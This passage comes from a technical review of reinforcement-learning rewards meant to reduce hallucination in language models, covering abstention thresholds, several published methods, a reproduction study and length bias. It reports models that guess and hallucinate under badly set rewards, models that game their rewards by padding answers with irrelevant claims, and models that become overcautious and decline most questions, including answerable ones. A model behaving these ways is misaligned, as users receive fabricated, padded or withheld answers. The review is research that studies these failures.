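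KLCF has a clearer advantage in efficiency. With parallel processing, its factual reward took 2.0 seconds per response, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. It made no searches, while FActScore made about 52 and VeriScore about 33. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours, but developers can reuse both in later training runs.

Li and colleagues based their method on the idea that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining. They treat factual training as a way to get the model to state reliably what it already knows, which is close to how other researchers describe training for reasoning. The checklist leaves out any fact that never appears in the model's eight responses, as well as any correct fact that Wikipedia does not confirm. Li and colleagues accept the first limit deliberately because they want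 to make the model honest about its existing knowledge rather than teach it new facts.

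## Rewarding short answers for being right or admitting ignorance

A one-line answer is easier to score than a biography because a program or a language model can compare it with a reference answer. How to reward "I don't know" is less clear, because it is neither right nor wrong. The reward for this response largely determines whether the model still gives it after training.

### The confidence at which answering pays

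The usual verifiable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake or an abstention. Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess at hard exam questions, and argue that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks reward guessing in the same way.

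Let c be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering then earns c × (correct reward) + (1 − c) × (wrong reward) on average. Setting this equal to the abstention reward and solving for c gives the confidence above which answering pays:

threshold = (abstention reward − wrong reward) / (correct reward − wrong reward)

Researchers have chosen very different thresholds, often without stating them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For the same outcomes, *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2, +1 and −1, and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1, 0.1 and 0. Binary RAR penalises only false statements, so a correct answer and an abstention both earn 1.

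The last column of the table shows the advantage GRPO would assign to an abstention in a group of four responses, where one of the others is correct and two are wrong.

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.42 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
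| KnowRL (answer only) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | +0.58 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

The sign in the last column follows from the formula. An abstention scores above the group's average exactly when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below the threshold. Here that share is one third, so training discourages abstention under the first two rewards and encourages it under the other three. Under the reward used by Wei and colleagues, a group with an abstention discourages abstention only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe this as happening whenever the group also has at least one correct answer.

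With a threshold of 1, the reward alone never favours answering over abstaining, so Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to preserve correct answers. If a model initially answers a question correctly 40% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is wrong the other 50%, the optimal model under a weak penalty answers correctly about 80% of the time and abstains about 20%, which keeps the original four-to-one ratio.

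Developers can also choose how confident a model should be before it answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold at λ/(1 + λ). It suggests λ = 1 for homework help, for a threshold of 50%, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, for a threshold of 99%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to estimate its chance of being correct and to abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold that the user sets.

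### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They instructed the models to reason first and to answer "I don't know" if unsure. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared each answer with the reference answer.

They compared TruthRL with ordinary training to imitate reference answers and with several methods that let the model admit ignorance. One of these, R-Tuning, samples 256 responses to each training question, changes the reference answer to "I don't know" if all 256 are wrong, and then trains the model to imitate the references. Another, RLKF, trains on preferences among correct answers, abstentions and errors. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the four sets, as percentages of all questions. The abstention figures are what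 remains after subtracting the correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct, no documents | Abstained | Wrong | Correct, with documents | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 |
| Imitation | 24.8 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 11.1 | 48.8 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 40.4 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
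| RL, right or wrong only | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 0.1 | 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and eliminated abstention, as expected from the formula. Without documents, TruthRL reduced the original model's wrong answers by about three fifths, while correct answers fell by only 1.1 percentage points. With retrieved documents, the model also gave more correct answers than before training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without documents, correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

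On-policy training helped here too. With documents, the Llama model answered 51.1% of questions incorrectly after DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. Refreshing the pairs after each round lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

The paper's main measure, the truthfulness score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the training reward averaged over the test questions, so a model trained on that reward has an advantage. A model that declined every question would score 0. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without documents, a score of 0 would be higher than every baseline's and only 5.7 points lower than TruthRL's.

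Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward, which moves the threshold. On CRAG with documents, the results for the Llama model were:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 turned 7.5 points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of correct ones into abstentions. Raising it to 0.75 removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones. About 63% of the answers lost in that second step were therefore correct, which is within the 50% to 75% range the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer an abstention reward of 0, which has the highest truthfulness score, but a developer who considers an abstention half as good as a correct answer should prefer +0.5. *Rewarding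 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

The threshold also depends on the checker. If a checker accepts only a fraction q of correct answers, for example because it rejects different wording, the model's probability of being right must exceed threshold/q for answering to earn more reward on average than declining. With TruthRL's reward and a checker that accepts half of the correct answers, answering never earns more on average than declining. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right.

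### Why models can become too cautious

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions, one of the sets Wei and colleagues used for testing, and the models lost more correct answers. The Llama model's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, and its correct answers from 38.7% to 34.9%. On biomedical questions outside the training data, correct answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. After training, the Qwen model declined to answer 83.0% of NaturalQuestions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

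They trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups are common early in training, and abstaining in them has a positive advantage whenever it earns more than a mistake. How much more makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If seven responses are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earned 0.1 more than a mistake or 2 more. The updates also affect questions the model could have answered. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, so training on that group can't reverse the change.

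Gao and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on the whole group of responses. If any response is correct, correct answers earn +1 and both mistakes and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1. An earlier stage of training uses the right-or-wrong reward for part of the data, so that the model practises answering before it learns to decline. With this method, the Llama model answered 42.7% of NaturalQuestions questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly. Compared with their run of TruthRL's reward, it attempted 13 more questions per hundred and got a net 7.8 more right, a success rate of 60% on the additional attempts. At that rate, making them should have earned more than abstaining even under TruthRL's own reward. Some of these correct answers may come from the extra practice rather than from better decisions about when to answer.

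This method treats a question as known after a single correct answer, even a lucky guess. If a model is right one time in ten, a group of eight attempts contains at least one correct answer 57% of the time, and training then penalises the model for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use the whole set of sampled responses to estimate confidence, and adjust the advantage of abstaining accordingly. Their method outperformed TruthRL's fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

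### Checking the facts in the reasoning

Rewarding a correct final answer can reinforce invented facts in the reasoning. To address this, Ren and colleagues add two terms to the answer reward. One is +1 for correct formatting and −1 for incorrect formatting. The other is the share of facts in the chain of thought that a knowledge base supports, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and checks each one against retrieved passages.

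The fact term can shift the threshold of two thirds. If the share of supported facts were 0.3 higher in the reasoning before abstentions than in the reasoning before attempted answers, the threshold would rise to 0.77. Reasoning with no checkable facts scores 0, so a model that abstained without stating any would lose this part of the reward, which would lower the threshold.

Ren and colleagues tested the terms separately on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 300 from its Chinese counterpart.

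| Reward | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: abstained | Chinese SimpleQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.00% | 24.00% | 74.33% |
| Format and facts in reasoning | 80.67% | 17.33% | 75.33% |
| Format and answer | 60.67% | 37.33% | 41.00% |
| All three | 57.67% | 40.67% | 58.33% |

The answer reward accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the fact check to it cut wrong answers by another 3 points in English but raised them by 17 in Chinese. Without the answer reward, the fact check did not reduce wrong answers on either set, although it gave the best scores on two reasoning tests.

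Changing the abstention reward from +1 to −1 lowers the threshold to 0. In that run, abstentions rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess, and it ended up giving wrong answers to 78.67% of all SimpleQA questions. Ren and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the reward itself favours guessing.

### Questions with no answer, and answers from a supplied text

A model should also decline when a question has no answer, such as a mathematics problem that omits a necessary quantity. Wang and colleagues made a quarter of their mathematics training problems unanswerable. No answer to such a problem can be correct, so declining receives a higher reward than inventing a solution. They trained MiMo-7B-RL and Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. When the reward ignored the chain of thought, MiMo declined 82.0% of unanswerable mathematics problems after training,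 up from 40.6%, and Qwen declined 78.1%, up from 5.5%.

A model that declined every problem would score 100% on this test, because all the problems are unanswerable. Scores on AIME 2024, where every problem has an answer, help to show that the models don't do this. MiMo's score rose from 49.2% to 66.6%, but Qwen's fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the quality of their training data caused Qwen's decline.

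The same training included long answers based on a supplied text of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. A language model splits each answer into claims, and the reward is 1 only if the text supports all of them, minus small penalties for garbled or uninformative writing. Unlike a check against the web, this measures whether the answer stays within what the user provided. On a test of this, the share of MiMo's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35.0% to 82.3%. Part of the gain came from the average number of claims falling from 14.2 to 6.2, since an answer with fewer claims is less likely to include an unsupported one.

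Whether the model abstained depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model stopped declining unanswerable questions altogether. They recommend including such an instruction in every deployed system.

### Schulman's argument about imitation

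The idea of using rewards to teach models when to abstain predates these experiments. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model to fabricate. In his example, the training data answers a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with "Solo". A model that has already learned this fact learns to state it, but a model that hasn't learns to produce a plausible title anyway, even though the example is correct. The people who write the examples can't avoid this because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman thought that imitation could teach a model to express uncertainty, but that reinforcement learning was needed to teach it when to do so.

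Goldberg (2023) extended the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model that makes things up will usually be wrong and score badly, so reinforcement learning should teach it to rely on what it knows or to abstain. He suggested high rewards for correct answers, fairly low ones for abstentions and strongly negative ones for mistakes, and warned that models might abstain too often. He also noted that if a model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reward, so it may first have to learn to abstain by imitation.

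Readers who commented on the essay raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might teach it the missing fact instead of a habit of guessing. The other was that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT experiments, models trained by imitation hallucinated less than those trained further with human feedback. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model.

Later experiments support the claim about imitation. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that models tend to respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to examples beyond their knowledge. In the TruthRL comparison without documents, training a model to imitate the reference answers eliminated abstention and raised the share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%.

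The same findings weaken the claim that only rewards can teach abstention. Imitation can teach a model to say "I don't know" if the training responses for unfamiliar examples say that, though it seems to do so less accurately. R-Tuning and TruthRL made the Llama model decline almost the same share of questions without documents, 46.6% and 48.5%, but the model answered only 19.9% correctly after R-Tuning, compared with 31.0% after TruthRL. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions, although the original model could solve 83.0% of them. Reinforcement learning alone is not enough either, since the right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention as thoroughly as imitation without "I don't know" responses did.

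### Better scores without more knowledge

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. If it learns to decline 40 of the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 30% to 50%, even though it has learned no new facts. It has become better at identifying which answers are likely to be wrong, since declining 40 questions at random would have left its accuracy at about 30%. This helps readers who would have believed the wrong answers, but accuracy on attempted questions can also rise when the model withholds most of its correct answers.

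The next table gives results before and after training. For Wang and colleagues, it shows the version whose reward did not depend on the chain of thought, and lists every response that was neither correct nor wrong as an abstention.

| Training and test | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, DeepSeek 7B, SimpleQA | 1.7% → 1.7% | 20.3% → 40.7% | 78.0% → 57.7% | 2.1% → 2.8% |
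| Wang and colleagues, MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% → 1.9% | 47.0% → 85.7% | 51.1% → 12.4% | 3.6% → 13.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 0.7% | 26.7% → 94.3% | 70.6% → 5.0% | 3.7% → 12.3% |
| TruthRL, Llama 8B, CRAG with documents | 48.8% → 56.6% | 7.7% → 24.0% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 52.9% → 74.5% |

KnowRL's model got 5 of 300 questions right both before and after training, and 61 wrong answers became abstentions. MiMo's number of correct answers also stayed level, while most of its wrong answers disappeared. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on attempted questions improved almost as much as MiMo's, but its number of correct answers fell by about three quarters. Only the TruthRL run increased the share of all questions answered correctly, and its model had documents to read.

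The KnowRL result also shows that training can stop far short of the behaviour its reward favours. With a threshold of two thirds, the model should have declined nearly every SimpleQA question, but it still attempted 59% of them and got 2.8% of those right.

To detect such cases, researchers need to report the percentages of all questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, both before and after training. Readers can calculate accuracy on attempted questions from these figures, but that accuracy alone doesn't show how many questions the model declined. A separate test in which the model must answer every question shows whether its knowledge has changed; for Binary RAR, accuracy on this test barely changed. For unanswerable questions, researchers need to check how often the model declines similar questions that do have an answer.

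## Whether the reported gains in factual accuracy hold up

Nearly all the gains described so far were reported by the researchers who designed the rewards, and each team chose its own model, prompts and scoring. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt five training methods. They first tried to repeat each published experiment, then applied all five methods to one model and scored the results in the same way. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and on the shared benchmark no method improved substantially on the original model.

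The five are FLAME, KnowRL, FactAlign, FAITH, and the reward for precision, detail and relevance from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

### FactAlign and FAITH

FactAlign, from Huang and Chen, uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of responses. Huang and Chen labelled a response good if its F1@100 exceeded 0.75, and a sentence good only if the evidence supported every claim in it. They trained in three rounds, sampling new responses from the latest model each time, and mixed in general preference data.

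On the small model Gemma-2B, F1@100 rose from 61.7% to 86.5%. The number of claims per answer doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. If we apply the F1 formula to these averages, the extra claims account for more than 90% of the gain. Llama-3-8B already made over 100 claims per answer. Its F1@100 rose less, from 80.0% to 87.3%, but its precision rose more, from 71.9% to 78.5%.

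In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make a model state reliably what it already knows. For each training question, they sample six answers and note whether any is correct and whether all six mean the same thing. They describe this "knowledge state" in the prompt and train the model with PPO. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty of up to 2 points that depends on the state. A second model then corrects the answers with passages from Wikipedia.

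As Dong and colleagues write the formula, the bonus depends on the question, not the answer, so it adds the same amount to every answer to a question and can't change which one scores best. A refusal scores no higher than a mistake, so guessing is always the better strategy.

In the paper's tests on Llama-3-8B, the model correctly answered 61.5% of known questions after ordinary imitation training. This rose to 72.3% after imitation training with the knowledge state in the prompt, 73.8% after PPO and 74.3% with retrieval. Reinforcement learning (PPO) thus accounted for 1.5 points of the 12.8-point gain.

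### Repeating the original experiments

The table compares the published results with those of Amatya and colleagues in each method's own setup.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: change in F1@100, Gemma-2B retrained | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
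| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO: precision on Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH: gain in precision from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME scored higher on biographies than in the published results, but so did the models it was compared with. It beat standard imitation followed by standard DPO by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the published results, and beat standard imitation alone by only 0.3. Most of the 2.6-point advantage therefore came from avoiding the loss of accuracy that standard DPO caused.

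The failed FactAlign run left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had also found no gain without it. In a paired test, however, the Llama-3-8B model they released scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the original model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

KnowRL's released model reproduced the published rise in accuracy, but that measure counts only the questions a model attempts. The model declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35).

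When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, the model ended up refusing 0.2% of the time in one run and 97% to 100% of the time in four others. The run with few refusals followed the paper, starting with an imitation stage and using a low learning rate. The other four skipped the imitation stage, used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times higher, or did both. KnowRL's reward favours refusing when the model's confidence is below two thirds, and the four runs with high refusal rates came closer to the behaviour it favours than the stable run did.

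The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. Amatya and colleagues predicted that it would fall far short of the published gains. Precision rose slightly, the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth, and the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. The run provides little evidence about what full training would do.

### Five methods on one model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, using adapters (small sets of added weights) and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. Each method began with its own imitation stage, except FactAlign, which started from a model that had already had one.

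The short questions came from SimpleQA and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Method | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | TruthfulQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 12.4% |
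| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 2.9% |

Models trained with FactGRPO and FAITH answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly because they guessed far more often. The FactGRPO model attempted about 40 more questions per 100 than the untrained model and answered 1.8 more correctly. On TruthfulQA, the FactGRPO and FAITH models' scores fell by 18 and 25 points, respectively.

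For long answers, Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of instructions that require factual answers. They also recalculated the scores after using a language model to remove claims irrelevant to the prompt. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained model.

| Method | Biographies: precision | Supported claims | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision | F1@19, relevant claims |
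|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 12.0 | 28.3% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 29.4% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 28.4% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 28.1%* | 11.3 | 23.7%* | 0.291* | 58.2% | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 30.1% | 0.342* | 62.4% | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 37.2%* | 0.036* | 10.1%* | 0.012* |

Only two results are significantly better than the untrained model's. The first is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which is higher only because its biographies are about three words long. The second is FactGRPO's F1 on biographies, which is 0.017 higher, but this gain is no longer significant if the target number of claims is raised from 20 to 23.

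Most of the changes came from imitation rather than the reinforcement learning that followed. FactGRPO's TruthfulQA score had already fallen to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began. Its F1 on biographies, with irrelevant claims included, was 0.394 after imitation and 0.384 after reinforcement learning. FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to 3 during imitation of short reference answers, and they stayed at 3 after PPO.

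Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between on-policy and offline training matters little. But neither kind of training moved the models much beyond the imitation stage, so the experiment had little chance of revealing a difference.

### What the rewards paid for

As in the Leon Wildes example, FactGRPO can reward facts that don't answer the question. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. If the model had stopped after saying it had no information, it would have made no claims and scored 0.

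That example comes from a first run, in which Amatya and colleagues left out the relevance term. Restoring it made no measurable difference. The term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, which still rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward clearly permits it, but the short run doesn't show that the model learned to do it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers; the highest was 46%. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision less than the untrained model's on biographies (4.1 points against 6.8) but more on Alpaca-Fact (15.3 against 12.7). The padding in the longer runs by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is better evidence of learned reward hacking.

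Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FactGRPO's model scored highest under its own reward only because all the other models lost a full point for failing that reward's format check. Under FLAME's reward, the untrained model's answers scored higher than those of FLAME's own model.

Most of KnowRL's reward didn't work on open-ended prompts. The model never produced the tags that the format term checks for, and the fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which an ordinary question doesn't supply. FAITH's reward accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer, so a fragment can count as correct, but the short reference answers used for imitation explain the three-word biographies more directly.

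### How reliable the scores are

A real improvement could also go unnoticed because the measure is poor. Amatya and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the scoring at a time:

- Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the models that answered at length.
- Extracting claims twice from the same text produced identical lists for fewer than half of the responses.
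- Changing the target number of claims, K, moved F1 by more than 0.1 for identical responses.
- Leaving out answers with no claims, instead of scoring them zero, raised FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10.1% to 78.1%.
- Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

The source of evidence made the largest difference for models that wrote full answers. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. FLAME and FactGRPO ranked below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.

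Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. In 78% of cases, they agreed on whether web evidence supported the claim. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it tends to understate precision. The relevance filter had a similar bias, as it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

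In a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, these rates imply that VeriScore accepts about 73% of supported claims and 4% of unsupported ones. If that held generally, VeriScore would measure a true ten-point gain in precision as roughly seven points. Such errors could hide a small improvement, but not one as large as the roughly 20-point gains published for FactGRPO.

### What the reproduction leaves open

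Short training is a more likely reason for missing a large effect. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They also trained adapters, which may learn less than a fully trained model. FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers, but on the common benchmark Llama-3.1-8B imitated answers from the older Llama-2-70B. KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions, although Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method.

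The study's results are good evidence that published scores depend heavily on the setup. They are weak evidence that rewarding accuracy cannot work, because the study doesn't cover Binary RAR, TruthRL or KLCF.

### Two rewards retrained as baselines

*Only Say What You Know* fills part of this gap. It repeats the training with two existing reward designs, the VeriScore-based reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and Binary RAR, and compares the results with its own method. The comparison uses five models and five sets of long-form questions. The table gives average precision and recall, each listed in the order untrained model, VeriScore reward, Binary RAR.

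| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1%, 55.5%, 54.9% | 75.0%, 73.4%, 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2%, 60.3%, 62.7% | 79.4%, 78.0%, 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7%, 64.9%, 63.8% | 79.9%, 81.1%, 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4%, 54.4%, 54.6% | 63.2%, 73.5%, 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9%, 63.0%, 62.6% | 67.7%, 80.6%, 81.0% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised average F1 from 61.5% to about 68%, a clear gain that did not appear on the common benchmark of Amatya and colleagues. But precision stayed level, so the answers contained more supported claims but about the same share of unsupported ones. The Llama models also had to learn by imitation to reason before answering, which may account for some of the added detail. The Qwen3 models, which could already reason, gained little or nothing.

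The conflict with the original results is clearest on biographies. The claim counts that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B imply that Binary RAR raised the share of correct claims from about 29% to 63%. In the retrained version, precision on biographies started at 30.7% and ended at 29.6%. The gain has yet to be reproduced in another team's training run, but this doesn't refute the original finding, because researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

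The method in *Only Say What You Know* improved precision more, and its main stage uses no reinforcement learning. The researchers use VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to keep only what the reliable steps support. The model then learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. Precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8% on Qwen3-8B and from 62.9% to 70.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Recall fell on Qwen3-8B, from 79.4% to 73.1%. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so these gains also need checking with another measure.

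### Reports on leading models

In the system cards that accompany its new models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no sources to consult. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A lower confidence threshold would produce this pattern. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, but says that Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

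Outsiders can find such results hard to interpret. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy point out that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain in GPT-6 Astra's system card how it ran its tests. Successive models can also differ in size, data and several stages of training, so readers can't tell from a new model's lower error rate how much a reward for accuracy contributed.

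## When rewards change length unintentionally

Several of the rewards for accuracy made answers longer or shorter as a side effect. Length also drifts, usually upwards, when the reward is unrelated to factual accuracy. Reward models trained on people's preferences tend to score longer responses higher, and GRPO's formula weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Because the first problem is in the reward and the second is in the algorithm, fixing one does not fix the other.

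### Reward models that score longer responses higher

A longer answer can be better because it contains more useful information, and people who compare two answers often choose the longer one. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to give longer answers higher scores for their length alone, and the policy can then raise its score by writing more.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference-based training came from longer responses. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of answers to general questions; Stack, with preferences taken from votes on technical questions; and RLCD, with conversations and automatically generated preferences. They grouped responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward within each band. If training had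 only made responses longer, these averages would have stayed the same.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends on nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning, with language models standing in for human judges.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
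|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the length limit, so the model could gain less by writing more.

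A preference for long answers among the judges doesn't fully explain the success of the length-only reward. On WebGPT, it produced answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length-only reward won just 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model learns to write more descriptively.

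The preference data only mildly favoured longer responses. People or votes preferred the longer response in 56% of WebGPT pairs and 60% of Stack pairs, and automatic preferences favoured it in 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned little from most of the training pairs, and their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, largely followed length.

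Balancing the data, so that the shorter response was preferred as often as the longer one, worked well on Stack. The trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, however, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length fell only to 0.62.

### GRPO's division by response length

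GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. It averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses, which divides each token's weight by the length of its response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this weighting biases response length even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

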